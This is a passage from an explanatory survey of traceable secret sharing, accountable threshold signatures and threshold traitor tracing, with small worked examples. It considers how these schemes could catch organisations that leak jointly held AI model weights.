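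The hidden points of the 2024 scheme keep the investigator from making up for this with more queries, which might otherwise work with so few holders. Suppose the customer in the small example already has the share (2, 17) and tells the sellers that its point is 2. The sellers can then make the box ignore all other points. If the owner drew the points from 2¹²⁸ possibilities, an investigator who guesses will practically never get an answer.

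An investigator who learns the right point, perhaps from the holder it belongs to, still cannot complete the trace. Two queries at x = 2 give only one value of the parabola whose roots are the hidden points, and the trace needs two. Getting the second would require queries at another point.

### Boxes with labels

Goyal, Jain and Partap found boxes that escape all the earlier guarantees, and responded with stricter definitions. In their model, each box has a *label*, a set I of holders. The box only has to work when it receives the shares of the holders in I, and its builders can make it do anything on other inputs. The box made for the customer with the point 2 would have one holder in its label.

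The new definition also counts a box as working if it can distinguish between two secrets, whereas the 2024 definition requires it to output the secret. For example, a box might return all but the last 20 bits of a 128-bit key. The customer could find the missing bits with about a million attempts, but the 2024 guarantee doesn't cover this box because it never outputs the whole key. The new definition covers it because it can distinguish any two keys that differ in the first 108 bits.

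Goyal, Jain and Partap also needed new definitions because they wanted to trace leaks under any *access structure*, the rule that determines which groups of holders can open the secret. They note that natural adaptations of the older definitions become vacuous in this general setting. Suppose that 100 holders form 50 pairs, and that two holders can open the secret only if they belong to the same pair. A box sold by holder 1 can work with only one of the other 99 holders. A definition that covers only boxes that work for at least 5 per cent of random holders would therefore not cover this box, or one sold by any other holder acting alone. With a label, the box only has to work for holder 1's partner.

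Cryptographers now distinguish several guarantees, and for each of them there is either a scheme or a proof that it cannot exist:

| Guarantee | Boxes that the tracer must handle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ∅-strong | Every box whose label contains none of its builders | Possible |
| Strong | Every labelled box, including those with builders in the label | Impossible |
| Hiding | Boxes without labels, built by holders who do not know the access structure | Possible |
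| Hidden mildly strong | A class that bridges the strong and hiding models | Possible |
| Stateful | Boxes that keep information between queries | Impossible |

If J is the coalition that built the box, ∅-strong traceability applies when I and J have no member in common. Goyal, Jain and Partap's scheme for it uses *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which scrambles programs so thoroughly that nobody can tell apart two scrambled programs of equal size that compute the same thing. Known methods are far too slow for practical use. Their paper also contains a scheme that needs only one-way functions, but it presumably achieves something weaker, since they left open which assumptions ∅-strong traceability requires. Farràs and Guiot answered that question in 2026 with a scheme that needs no computational assumptions. This removes a practical obstacle to the guarantee, although the scheme has yet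 to be proven in use.

Sellers could exploit the difference between ∅-strong and strong traceability. Suppose holders 1 and 2 collude and the threshold is three. They put holder 1's share in the box, along with a hash of holder 2's share, and give holder 2's share to the customer separately. The box works only if the customer enters that exact share and one more, so its label contains holder 2, who helped to build it. An investigator who seizes the box without that share can't get any answers from it. The arrangement is risky for holder 2, because the customer now has their share, but the ∅-strong guarantee does not apply to this box.

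Goyal, Jain and Partap proved that no scheme can close this gap completely. Strong traceability would require one scheme whose tracer succeeds for every coalition J, every label I and every box that works as labelled, and they showed that each scheme fails for at least one such combination. The ∅-strong schemes succeed whenever I and J are disjoint, so their failures must involve labels that include a seller. Some boxes with such labels may still be traceable. The owner in the example might well be able to trace holder 1 by supplying holder 2's genuine share.

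### Rules that the holders do not know

Farràs and Guiot (2025) instead use a model in which boxes have no labels and the holders do not know the access structure. They build on *anonymous secret sharing*, in which a share does not reveal who holds it. Sellers can't tell from a share whose it is or which groups can open the secret, so they have little information for making a box that works for some groups and fails for others. A customer could still reveal something about its own share and order a box to match, and a model without labels does not seem to cover that.

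An owner who stores a key with ten cloud providers may be able to keep the access structure secret. Companies or governments that share control of a model probably could not, because they would negotiate over who can open it and write a rule such as "any three of five" into the contract. A government is also unlikely to accept an arrangement in which it doesn't know whether two of its rivals could run the model without it.

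Because strong traceability is impossible, Farràs and Guiot introduced *hidden mildly strong traceability* in 2026 as a compromise between strong traceability and their own earlier model. They consider it relevant in practice, and they give a scheme for every access structure, again without computational assumptions. These schemes can't cover every box that strong traceability covers, because that would contradict the impossibility proof. They also hide the access structure from the holders, so they are no easier to reconcile with a published contract.

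### Colluders who run a joint protocol

Sellers can run an MPC protocol with Trudy that gives her only the secret, instead of supplying a box. Goyal, Song and Srinivasan left this case open.

This can be very simple. On the earlier line, 7 + 3x modulo 17, holder 1 has the value 10 and holder 2 has 13. The secret is twice the first value minus the second. Holder 1 doubles 10 to get 20, which is 3 modulo 17. Holder 2 negates 13 to get −13, which is 4 modulo 17. They agree on a random number, say 5. Holder 1 adds it and sends Trudy 8, while holder 2 subtracts it and sends 16. Trudy adds these to get 24, which is 7 modulo 17, the secret.

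Trudy has received two numbers that add up to 7, and all 17 such pairs were equally likely. Holders 1 and 3 could have sent her the same two numbers after multiplying their shares by different factors. If Alice seizes everything Trudy received, she gets only the secret and random noise. The traceable scheme of 2021 would require a longer protocol, but general MPC methods can handle that too. The security definition of MPC requires that Trudy could have produced a convincing record of the whole session from its result alone, so such a record can't be used to convict anybody.

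At least t holders have to take part, and that many could also rebuild the secret without MPC. But MPC lets them do it without trusting each other, because no holder sees another's share. Otherwise, the first holder to reveal a share gives the others a chance to take the secret and leave, or to keep the evidence. Trudy could provide the MPC software.

Goyal, Song and Srinivasan defend tracing by comparing it to encrypted broadcasts. A subscriber can decrypt a programme and stream it over an anonymous channel, leaving nothing to trace, yet broadcasters have widely used traitor tracing. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a pirate broadcaster has to keep streaming for as long as customers want to watch and can be found or interrupted during that time. Holders who sell a key or a set of weights need to run their protocol only once.

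Fewer than t holders can use the same method if the buyer joins the protocol and supplies the missing shares. An investigator posing as a buyer can then query the sellers as if they were a box, but the sellers can remember every session and stop whenever they like, and the investigator has no file to copy. Evidence would have to come from outside the protocol, for instance from payments, or from one of the participants. An announcement from the cryptographers' association IACR (2025) describes secret sharing with snitching as an attempt to get evidence from participants by making illegal reconstruction produce a proof, even when distrustful colluders use MPC.

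## Public proofs and threshold schemes that record who took part

A reconstruction box can be traced to its sellers only if someone with the tracing key queries it. Suppose five organisations share a secret and one of them also keeps this key. If that organisation is among the sellers, it can decline to investigate, and it can give the key to its accomplices, who can then build a box that rejects test shares. An outside investigator would have less reason to do either, but the five organisations would have to agree on one and rely on it for as long as the secret matters.

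Checking an accusation is separate from investigating a leak. If everybody has the verification key, an accused holder can expose false evidence, and a government can check whether a rival's accusation is true. But the key doesn't help someone who suspects a leak and can't persuade the investigator to look into it.

### Why a public tracing key helps the sellers

The owner could also publish the tracing key so that anyone could run a trace. In the Shamir-based scheme from 2024, however, the sellers' box could then use the key to check every share it is given.

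Verifiable secret sharing causes the same difficulty even without a tracing key. Its public records let holders tell genuine shares from false ones, and a box can use them the same way. In a small example of Feldman's 1987 scheme, the secret is 7 and the line is 7 + 3x. The owner works with powers of 2 modulo 23, which repeat every eleven steps, so the owner calculates the shares modulo 11. Holders 1, 2 and 3 receive 10, 2 and 5. The owner also publishes 2⁷ = 13 and 2³ = 8. Holder 2 can check the share 2 because 13 × 8² and 2² both equal 4 modulo 23.

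If an investigator invents the share (2, 5), the same check gives 2⁵ = 9 instead of 4. A box that makes this comparison returns nothing, while a customer with the genuine share gets the secret. (With numbers this small, anyone could find the 7 by trying all eleven exponents. In a group of realistic size that is infeasible, as long as the secret itself is hard to guess.)

Baghery and colleagues conclude that tracing with invalid shares does not suit verifiable secret sharing. Luong and colleagues call this conflict the "Provenance Paradox" because a box can reject test shares that do not come from the public record.

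### Tracing without a designated investigator

Dey and colleagues remove both private keys. In their *collaborative traceable secret sharing*, a threshold number of holders trace the box together, so a single organisation can no longer block a trace by withholding the key. Anyone can check the result. They give one version based on Shamir's scheme and one based on Blakley's, and the shares in both are only slightly longer than before.

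Several sellers together might still prevent a trace by staying away. With five holders and a threshold of three, two sellers leave three honest holders, which is enough if a trace also needs three. If both thresholds are four, three sellers leave only two honest holders, too few to complete the trace without them. Sellers who do join will at least learn that an investigation is under way.

A committee of outsiders could do the tracing instead, but then the committee can collude. *VeilFL* (2026) illustrates this in federated learning, where many participants train one model without handing over their data. The participants are anonymous, and identifying one who misbehaves takes two quorums. The first recovers a pseudonymous handle that links faults by the same participant. The second connects the handle to an entry in a directory, and its honest members cooperate only after a set number of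 linked faults. The security proof covers colluding groups below each quorum's threshold, but the threat model excludes a corrupted quorum.

In TSS-PV, by Luong and colleagues, the owner instead creates dummy shares during the original distribution and commits to them in the public record along with the real ones. The owner does this before anyone builds a box, and the dummies look like real shares in the record, so the sellers' box can't reject a dummy for lacking a public origin.

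A prototype ran on ordinary hardware with 32 to 256 parties:

| Step | 32 parties | 256 parties |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the distribution | about 14 ms | about 107 ms |
| Tracing a box | about 0.23 s | about 78 s |
| Checking the trace | about 0.13 s | about 26 s |

These delays are trivial for a handful of organisations. Luong and colleagues describe the computation needed for tracing as quadratic in the number of parties, so eight times as many parties should take 64 times as long, but the measured time rises about 340-fold. Operations left out of the quadratic count may explain the gap, or the thresholds may differ between the two sizes.

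The assumption of a *perfect* box is a bigger limitation. TSS-PV guarantees tracing and protection against framing only for boxes that always answer correctly when they receive valid shares. Sellers could make a box that fails on one valid input in ten and lose few customers. The proof wouldn't cover that box, though tracing might still work on it in practice. The 2024 model did allow for boxes that make mistakes.

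The scheme relies less on the owner's honesty. Even if the owner is malicious, anyone can check the distribution, and the owner cannot frame an honest holder. Tracing, however, requires the owner to distribute the shares honestly. If one of five rival states trained the model and split it, the other four would have some protection against false accusations by that state, but no assurance that a trace would find the real sellers.

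(For decoders, which a quorum can build, Canard, Papon and Phan (2025), in *Public Traceability in Threshold Decryption*, describe a trace that anyone can run without a secret key.)

### Signatures that identify their signers

All these methods start after a leak, once the investigator has a box. Another approach is to make holders leave evidence whenever they use their shares. Cryptographers have developed this approach furthest in threshold signatures. A digital signature is a number that only the owner of a private key can compute for a given message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. In a threshold signature scheme, n signers hold shares of the private key, and at least t of them must cooperate to sign.

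An ordinary threshold signature doesn't show which t signers cooperated, just as a secret rebuilt from Shamir shares doesn't show which holders supplied them.

Micali, Ohta and Reyzin (2001), in *Accountable-Subgroup Multisignatures*, warned that such anonymity could encourage cheating. In their example, senior officers enrich themselves by signing the sale of company assets, with a mathematical guarantee that nobody can tell who signed. They wanted a signature to prove to anyone, without a trusted third party, who had signed and that each signer stood behind the message. An *accountable threshold signature* does this and also requires at least t signers.

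Adding a list of names to an ordinary threshold signature doesn't prove who signed. In a scheme that needs three of six signers, a, b and c could sign and list d, e and f instead. If the scheme needs three of five, any two groups of three share at least one member, so at least one name on a false list would be genuine, but nobody could tell which.

The simplest solution is to give each signer a separate key and have them sign both the message and the full list of signers. Boneh and Komlo, in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, note that Bitcoin transactions with several signers use this kind of scheme. The signature gets longer with every signer, but this hardly matters for five organisations.

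Micali and colleagues designed a scheme in which the whole group produces one signature of the usual length. The verifier multiplies the public keys of the listed signers and checks the signature against the product. Multiplying the keys can let one member frame another. Suppose Alice's private key is 3 and her public key is 2³ = 8, again modulo 23. Mallory, who registers later, wants a product whose private key he knows. He picks 5, computes 2⁵ = 9, divides by Alice's 8 and registers the result, 4, as his public key. The product of the two public keys is now 8 × 4 = 9, so Mallory can use his 5 to sign for both of them. Several earlier schemes were open to attacks during key generation, so Micali and colleagues included this stage in their security definition.

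### Keeping the signers private until there is a dispute

Some organisations have good reasons to hide who signed. Boneh and Komlo give the example of a web server whose key is divided among several machines. If its signatures revealed the threshold, attackers would know how many machines they had to break into. A *private threshold signature* reveals neither the threshold nor the signers. By contrast, a bank that requires three of five executives to approve a transfer will want to know who approved a fraudulent one.

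Boneh and Komlo's scheme, TAPS, is meant to provide both accountability and privacy. The signers first make an accountable signature. A *combiner*, who collects their contributions, encrypts the signature so that a tracer's key can decrypt it, and adds a *zero-knowledge proof*. The proof convinces anyone that the encrypted text contains a valid signature without revealing anything else about it. The tracer identifies the signers by decrypting the text. Publishing the tracing key makes the scheme fully accountable, and destroying every copy of it makes the scheme fully private.

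Tracing therefore again depends on a tracer who holds a secret key and can decline to use it. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2024) criticises TAPS for assuming that the combiner and tracer are honest, and for not having anyone notarise the trace. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses*, address the opposite problem, a tracer who looks up signers without good cause. In their scheme, a group of hidden witnesses must help decrypt the signature before the tracer can read it. Their prototype took 217 milliseconds to combine a signature from five signers and 370 milliseconds to trace one with five witnesses.

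However, the signers choose the witnesses, so a quorum that plans to misuse its authority could pick witnesses who will never agree to a trace. For a shared model, it would be safer to let the other holders appoint the witnesses, or to publish the signers' names from the start, since five organisations that know one another gain little from hiding who signed.

Signers also need to replace their key shares from time to time, as Shamir recommended for ordinary shares. In *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*, Boneh, Partap and Rotem built the first accountable schemes that allow this without changing the public key.

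Recent work also aims for signatures that would withstand quantum computers. *LoTRS* (Jagganath, Esgin and colleagues, 2026) produces signatures that hide which members of a group signed. *Olingo* (Gur, Hough and colleagues, 2025) and *LaTSEC* (2026) provide *identifiable abort*, which means that if an attempt to sign fails, the protocol identifies who disrupted it.

A scheme can have identifiable abort without accountability, though the two are easily confused. LaTSEC's signature check includes the list of active signers, so nobody can change the list after signing. But the check uses the same public key for every quorum, and the list otherwise appears only inside the message. Signers who don't follow the protocol could presumably put other names on the list before they sign, as a, b and c did with the names of d, e and f.

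### Decryption with a proof from each participant

Baghery and colleagues apply the same idea to secret sharing and decryption. In *traceable verifiable secret sharing*, their remedy for self-destructing boxes, each holder adds a private number to its share and publishes a commitment to it. These commitments and the owner's form a single public key for both tracing and verification. This key can safely be public because the tracer checks proofs and doesn't need a box to accept a made-up share.

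The version based on Feldman's scheme doubles the size of a share. It needs a secret that is hard to guess, because anyone can test a guess against the owner's commitments. A random encryption key is hard to guess, but blocks of model weights may not be. The version based on Pedersen's scheme triples the size of a share but hides even predictable secrets. Both versions assume an honest majority. A threshold of t requires at least 2t − 1 holders, so with five holders the threshold can be at most three.

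Their decryption scheme builds on ElGamal encryption. Take the shares 10 and 2 from the Feldman example, with the secret 7 as the private key and 2⁷ = 13 as the public key. A sender who wants to encrypt the message 3 picks a random number, say 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16 together with 3 × 13⁴, which is 8 modulo 23. The holders then proceed as follows:

1. Holder 1 computes 16¹⁰ = 13 and holder 2 computes 16² = 3. These are their partial decryptions.
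2. Each holder attaches a zero-knowledge proof. If holder 1 chose 9 as its private number and published 2⁹ = 6, it proves that it knows two numbers. One turns 2 into 12 and 16 into 13 when used as an exponent, and the other turns 2 into 6. Anyone can work out the 12 from the owner's commitments.
3. The secret is twice the first share minus the second, so anyone can combine the partial decryptions as 13² / 3 = 18. Dividing the 8 by 18, modulo 23, gives the message, 3.

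The output includes the proofs and a bit string marking which holders supplied valid ones. Neither holder 2 nor the owner can produce holder 1's proof without knowing the 9.

But step 3 uses only the partial decryptions. If the two holders send the 13 and the 3 to a buyer and leave out the proofs, the buyer still gets the message. The scheme counts as secure under the formal definition of traceability in Baghery and colleagues' paper if the tracer either identifies participants correctly or finds no valid proof and names nobody. Colluders who leak the secret without any proofs therefore do not violate the guarantee.

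When the holders rebuild the secret itself, they may publish their complete shares, which serve as their own proof. Everyone who sees these shares learns holder 1's private number, 9, and can later produce valid proofs in that holder's name. Any later evidence against the holders who published their shares is therefore worthless until they choose new private numbers. Decryption avoids this problem because the zero-knowledge proofs don't reveal the numbers.

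### Three signatures for a release of weights

Suppose organisations A, B, C, D and E agree that nobody may release a model's weights without signatures from three of them. A sixth party keeps the weights in a vault and opens it only for a valid accountable signature. A, B and C approve a release to an outside laboratory, against the wishes of D and E. Their signature identifies all three, and they can't shift the blame to the other two.

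With a private threshold signature, D and E, who did not sign, could still work out who did if they believed each other, but they would have no way to prove it to a court.

In this arrangement the five hold signing keys, and pooling those keys doesn't give them the weights. Even if they combine their keys on a private server, they still have to present a signature to the vault. Boneh and Komlo similarly note that if a rogue web server signs with stolen key shares, the tracer can use the signatures to identify the machines that the attacker broke into. Secret colluders can therefore be traced as long as they need to show a signature to someone else. However, tracing identifies only keys, so an organisation whose key was stolen will look like one that signed willingly. The vault's operator can also copy the weights without a signature.

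The five organisations might not trust a vault and might instead split the weights among themselves, with a threshold of three. Official releases would still need signatures, but any three shares can rebuild the file without them. A, B and C can send their shares to a rented server, rebuild the file and delete everything else without signing anything. Ten groups of three could have done this, and each organisation belongs to six of them. Collaborative tracing and TSS-PV don't help, because they deal with boxes built from fewer than three shares. The proofs in Baghery and colleagues' scheme don't help either, because A, B and C can leave them out.

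An official record can even mislead investigators. Suppose A, B and C properly approved an evaluation in March, and a copy of the weights appears online in June. The log contains their three names, but the copy may have come from the evaluator, or from D and E together with one of the others. A complete log with no releases is more informative, because it rules out a leak by an authorised recipient. The owner who first split the weights would still be a suspect, along with all ten possible groups of three holders.

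## Tracing a decryption device sold by a quorum

If the owner encrypted the weights and split only the decryption key, any quorum of t holders can use their shares to build a decoder and sell it, without having to sign anything first. Broadcasters faced a simpler version of this problem in the 1990s, when one customer's keys were enough to build a decoder.

### Subscribers who can each decrypt alone

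*Tracing Traitors* (Chor, Fiat and Naor, 1994) studies a broadcaster who sends the same encrypted programme to many subscribers. If they all have the same key, nobody can tell which of them leaked it. The broadcaster could give each subscriber a different key and encrypt the programme's key separately for each one. That would make a leak easy to trace, but a broadcast to a million subscribers would have to carry a million encrypted keys.

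*Traitor tracing* schemes are designed to keep the broadcast short while making it possible to identify, from any pirate decoder, at least one of the subscribers who built it. They can't guarantee identifying more than one, because a group may build its decoder from a single member's keys.

In the early schemes, each subscriber received a selection of keys from a common pool. *Gossip Codes for Fingerprinting* describes how the broadcaster traces a decoder by counting how many of its keys each subscriber also has. The selections become large if many traitors may work together. For one early scheme, the *Handbook of Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) puts the extra data in the broadcast at about k⁴ log n for k traitors among n subscribers, so doubling the number of traitors multiplies the extra data by sixteen. Counting keys also requires the investigator to read them out of the decoder, so it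 is not black-box tracing.

### A codeword made of keys

Boneh and Naor (2008) found a black-box method in which the ciphertext stays the same length however many subscribers there are. It uses a fingerprinting code and works as follows:

1. The broadcaster assigns each subscriber a codeword of ℓ bits.
2. For each of the ℓ positions, the broadcaster creates two pairs of public and secret keys, one pair for 0 and one for 1. Each subscriber receives the secret key that matches their own bit.
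3. To send a message, the broadcaster picks a position at random and encrypts the message under both of its public keys. Every subscriber can open one of the two halves.

Here is a small code for three subscribers:

| Subscriber | Positions 1 to 3 | Positions 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 000 | 111 |
| 3 | 000 | 000 |

To test a decoder, the investigator puts different messages in the two halves, for instance a 0 under the 0-key and a 1 under the 1-key. Suppose subscribers 1 and 2 built the decoder together. At position 5 they have only the 1-key, so the decoder can return 1 or nothing. It can't detect the test because it can't decrypt the other half. At position 2 they have both keys, so the decoder can detect that the halves differ and return either 0 or 1.

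After one test at each position, the answers form a word. *Answering n^{2+o(1)} Counting Queries with Differential Privacy is Hard* (2012) uses test ciphertexts of this kind, which each user decrypts to the bits of their own codeword.

The *marking assumption* describes which words a coalition can produce. Where all its members have the same bit, the pirate word must have that bit or an unreadable mark, "?". Where their bits differ, the members can choose. Boneh and Shaw introduced the assumption in the 1990s for marks hidden in digital content, where it depends on pirates failing to find a mark that is the same in all their copies. In Boneh and Naor's scheme, it follows from the security of the encryption, since colluders who all have the same bit don't have the key for the other bit.

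Only subscriber 1 has a 1 in the first three positions, so the investigator accuses subscriber 1 if the word has a 1 there. If it doesn't, but has a 0 in the last three positions, the investigator accuses subscriber 3. Otherwise the word is 000111, and the investigator accuses subscriber 2.

Subscribers 1 and 3 differ in every position, so they could produce 000111 and frame subscriber 2. To prevent this, the broadcaster shuffles the six positions and keeps the order secret. The colluders then have a one in 20 chance of guessing which three positions belong together. With 15 positions in each group instead of three, their chance falls to one in 155 million.

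### How long the code must be

Larger groups need a shorter code, and the best known is the one Tardos published in 2003. For each position, the broadcaster secretly draws a probability, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each subscriber a 1 with that probability. An investigator with a pirate word then scores every subscriber on the positions where the word has a 1. Subscribers gain points for each 1 they have at those positions, with more points where a 1 is rare, and lose points for each 0.

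An innocent subscriber's score averages zero. The colluders' combined score rises with the number of positions whatever strategy they use, so in a long enough code at least one of them stands out. Tardos's formula for the length is

ℓ = 100 × c² × ⌈ln(1/ε)⌉

where c is the largest number of colluders and ε is the acceptable probability of accusing a given innocent subscriber. For five colluders and a probability of one in a million, the logarithm is 13.8, which rounds up to 14, and the code needs 100 × 25 × 14 = 35,000 positions. The investigator accuses anyone who scores above 1,400. Chance typically moves an innocent subscriber's score by no more than about 187, the square root of 35,000.

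The formula contains c² because the combined score is divided among c colluders. Doubling the number of colluders halves each one's part of the score, while random variation grows only with the square root of the code's length, so the code must be four times as long for a colluder to stand out equally well.

Later researchers have reduced the constant of 100 considerably. With only five subscribers in total, a code of the block type shown above also works, and Boneh and Shaw's formula gives it a length of about 3,200 positions for a similar error rate.

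### Films with several versions of a scene

AACS, the copy protection for Blu-ray and the discontinued HD DVD format, is a well-documented use of traitor tracing. Players have their own keys, and the operator can revoke a player's keys so that it can't play new discs.

Some pirates keep their player's keys to themselves and release only the decrypted film or the key to it. Jin and Lotspiech (2007), in *Renewable Traitor Tracing*, describe how AACS can trace them. A studio puts several versions of certain short scenes on the disc, and each player can decrypt only one version of each scene. The versions in a pirated copy work like the letters of a codeword, and after enough films they identify a player. (Marked copies of model weights would rely on the same idea.)

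In the best-known AACS leak, in early 2007, hackers extracted keys from software players and discussed their work on a public internet forum, so the operator hardly needed cryptographic tracing to find out which players had leaked. The operator revoked the affected keys in April, and users had to update their software to play new films. Revocation worked only for weeks, because another key was circulating by late May, around the time the first discs with the new protection reached the shops.

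Little is publicly known about how many anonymous pirates the different scene versions have exposed. A successful trace also identifies a player, which the operator can disable, but not necessarily the person who used it. With a split key, the trace would lead directly to a named organisation, though not necessarily to a willing seller.

### Why a quorum's key is anonymous

Tracing is harder when several holders have to decrypt together. A quorum can recover an ordinary threshold key, like any secret shared by Shamir's method, and use it to build a decoder that contains no shares. If the colluders instead include shares they have calculated for other holders, a whistleblower who finds those shares will accuse the wrong people.

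Boneh and colleagues point out that holders can therefore accept a bribe without risk. On some of the blockchains they consider, decryption requires two thirds of the validators, the computers that approve new blocks. If someone could trace a decoder to particular validators, the network could confiscate their deposits.

In their *threshold traitor tracing*, the investigator must find at least one member of a coalition of t or more holders, and must practically never name anybody outside it. Instead of a full decryption, the decoder only has to tell the correct key for a ciphertext from a random one, with a probability noticeably above one half. Boneh and Naor's original method covered only decoders that decrypt fully and with high probability. (Naor and Pinkas had already used the name "threshold traitor tracing" for something else, the tracing of decoders whose success rate exceeds a given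 threshold.)

Splitting both secret keys at each position among the holders is the obvious way to adapt Boneh and Naor's scheme, but it would leave an honest quorum unable to read most messages. Suppose the threshold is three, and at some position holders A and B have the bit 0 while C has the bit 1. Together they can produce two partial decryptions of one half and one of the other, but decrypting either half takes three.

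### Two kinds of key that fit together

Boneh and colleagues solve this with *bipartite threshold encryption*. Each ciphertext again has a left half for holders with the bit 0 and a right half for holders with the bit 1, but any t holders can decrypt it with any mix of left and right keys. If they all have left keys, however, they can't tell whether the right half is genuine.

The earlier ElGamal example, which used powers of 2 modulo 23 and exponents modulo 11, shows how this is possible. For one position of the code, the owner splits the secret 7 into the shares 10, 2 and 5, with a threshold of two. The owner also draws two secret divisors, say 2 for left keys and 3 for right keys. Holder 1 has bit 0 and receives the left key 10/2 = 5. Holder 2 has bit 1 and receives the right key 2/3, which is 8 modulo 11 because 8 × 3 = 24 leaves a remainder of 2. The public key consists of 2⁷ = 13, 2²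 = 4 and 2³ = 8.

A sender picks the random number 4 and encrypts the message with the key 13⁴ = 18. The ciphertext contains the left half 4⁴ = 3 and the right half 8⁴ = 2. Holder 1 computes 3⁵ = 13 from the left half, and holder 2 computes 2⁸ = 3 from the right half. These partial decryptions are the same as in the earlier example because each divisor cancels out, so they again combine to 13²/3 = 18.

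To test the decoder, the investigator replaces the right half with 16, which belongs to a different random number. Holder 2 now computes 16⁸ = 12, and the two holders get 13²/12 = 16 instead of 18. If both had left keys, they would have ignored the right half and still got 18. So if a false right half changes the decoder's behaviour, at least one coalition member must have a right key at this position.

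The investigator compares the decoder's behavior on three kinds of input: both halves genuine, only the left half genuine, and neither half genuine. If the decoder behaves differently on the last two, the investigator records a 0. If it behaves differently only on the first two, the investigator records a 1. If there is no clear difference, the investigator records a "?". The investigator then uses the fingerprinting code to identify a holder from the resulting string of symbols.

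Colluders can still calculate some of the other holders' keys. If holders 1 and 2 both have left keys at a position, they can work out holder 3's left key, because the left keys there lie on a line. But they learn nothing about the right keys at that position, so the word the investigator reads from their decoder still satisfies the marking assumption.

### What tracing costs

The ciphertext contains only a position number and two group elements, but the keys are long. With 35,000 positions and 32 bytes for each number, a holder's key takes up about 1.1 megabytes and the public key about 3.4. Boneh and colleagues also have a version based on *pairings*, an operation on elliptic curves, that reduces the public key to three group elements. A real code would have to be longer to tolerate some positions where the decoder doesn't work. The length of the best construction they cite grows roughly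 with the square of the number of holders.

Tracing takes many queries. The investigator tries each kind of input λ² times at every position, which comes to about 1.7 billion queries with λ = 128 and 35,000 positions. Even then, the error bound in Boneh and colleagues' theorem is greater than 1, so it guarantees nothing. Reducing the bound's main term to one in a million would require a λ of about 920, or about 90 billion queries. Their analysis is probably too cautious, and an investigator who has the decoder as a file can run thousands of copies at once.

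Five organisations may be able to use a simpler scheme, which Boneh and colleagues mention as a trivial solution. The sender splits each message into n shares and encrypts one for each holder under that holder's own public key. An investigator can replace the shares with random ones in turn and see when the decoder stops working. Boneh and colleagues consider the scheme inefficient because the ciphertext has n parts, but five parts would add little work for an owner who only has to encrypt the key to a file of weights. The trivial scheme also identifies at least t colluders, whereas the fingerprinting code guarantees only one.

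In the main scheme, a single party generates all the keys, so a dishonest owner could build a decoder that points to any holder. Boneh and colleagues suggest that the holders and a tracing authority could generate the keys jointly, but leave this to future work.

### Schemes without long codes

Other forms of traitor tracing avoid the long keys. Goyal, Koppula and Waters (2019), in *Collusion Resistant Traitor Tracing from Learning with Errors*, gave the first ordinary scheme of its kind whose security follows from the hardness of *learning with errors*, a lattice problem about noisy linear equations. No efficient quantum algorithm for it is known. The scheme's ciphertexts grow only with a power of log n. Zhandry (2024), in *Optimal Traitor Tracing from Pairings*, made key and ciphertext sizes independent of the number of users.

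Das, Datta and colleagues (2025) achieved something similar for threshold decryption in *Optimal Threshold Traitor Tracing*, presented at Eurocrypt 2026. Public keys, holders' keys and ciphertexts all have sizes polynomial in λ and log n. In earlier threshold schemes that did not rely on indistinguishability obfuscation, some of these sizes grew at least with the cube root of n. The improvement matters for a committee of thousands but not for five organisations, since the cube root of 5 is only 1.7.

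One of their two schemes uses pairings, which a large quantum computer could break. The other is based on learning with errors, but they call it a candidate because it needs a secret sharing scheme with special properties. *Lattice-based Threshold Traitor Tracing with Public Traceability*, by Canard, Papon and Phan, says researchers have so far only conjectured that the underlying codes have these properties.

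The lattice scheme also has a gap between the number of holders who may learn something about the secret and the number needed to decrypt. Suppose there are five holders, any two of them together learn nothing, and decryption takes four. Three colluders might then learn something, but the tracing method doesn't cover them because they can't build a decoder on their own.

Canard and colleagues' own lattice scheme closes this gap and keeps the public tracing of their earlier scheme. Each position has Q keys instead of two, one for each letter of an alphabet, and each holder receives one key per position. The investigator randomizes more and more of the ciphertext's Q parts and records the letter at which the decoder's success rate drops. These letters form the pirate word. The code is a *traceability code*, meaning the codeword closest to the pirate word always belongs to a contributor. Anyone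 with the list of codewords can therefore complete the trace.

The sizes are given only as rates of growth. For f colluders among n holders, both Q and the code length grow as d log n / log(d log n), where d is at least f². Each ciphertext carries a single bit, so a 256-bit key needs 256 ciphertexts. The holders must also add so much random noise to their partial decryptions that, with λ = 128, every number in the ciphertext is longer than 128 bits.

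A more serious restriction is that the guarantee does not cover decoders that make too many mistakes. The code tolerates unreadable positions only if they make up less than 1/(f + 1) of the total. With five colluders and λ = 128, the scheme's conditions imply that the guarantee applies only to decoders that guess an encrypted bit correctly at least about 95 per cent of the time. Sellers could avoid the guarantee by offering a decoder that is right 90 per cent of the time, although an investigator might still catch them in practice.

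### Coalitions that are too small to decrypt

A coalition of f holders, where f is less than t, can build a decoder that needs partial decryptions from others. A fingerprinting code cannot trace this decoder. Boneh and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A *universal decoder* works whenever the colluders and the holders who supplied partial decryptions together number at least t. An *exact decoder* works only if the customer supplies exactly t − f partial decryptions, all from holders outside the coalition.

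Suppose there are five holders, the threshold is three, and holder 2 alone has built a universal decoder. The investigator supplies a partial decryption from holder 1, then adds one from holder 2 and finally one from holder 3. The decoder starts working only when it receives holder 3's partial decryption, so it didn't already have that one, and holder 3 is cleared. Starting with 3 and ending with 1 clears holder 1 in the same way. Adding holder 2's partial decryption never makes the decoder start working, in any order, because the decoder already contains it. If the decoder always works as described, the full procedure identifies the whole coalition.

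The published procedure uses all the holders' key shares as the tracing key, so the investigator could decrypt everything. Five organisations would do better to give the investigator only their partial decryptions of the test ciphertext. A colluder might refuse, but refusing would look suspicious.

For exact decoders, Boneh and colleagues prove that tracing is impossible in general, because the investigator will practically never find a set of partial decryptions that the decoder accepts. Their proof is about large numbers of holders. If holder 2 has built an exact decoder in the example, the investigator has to supply partial decryptions from two holders. Of the ten possible pairs, the decoder fails with the four that include holder 2 and works with the other six.

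The proportion of working combinations shrinks as the group grows:

| Holders | Threshold | Colluders | Proportion of combinations that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 in 10 |
| 300 | 100 | 50 | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 500 | less than 1 in 10⁴³ |

Even with 300 holders, an investigator could find a working combination by trial and error. Only the group of 3,000 is out of reach.

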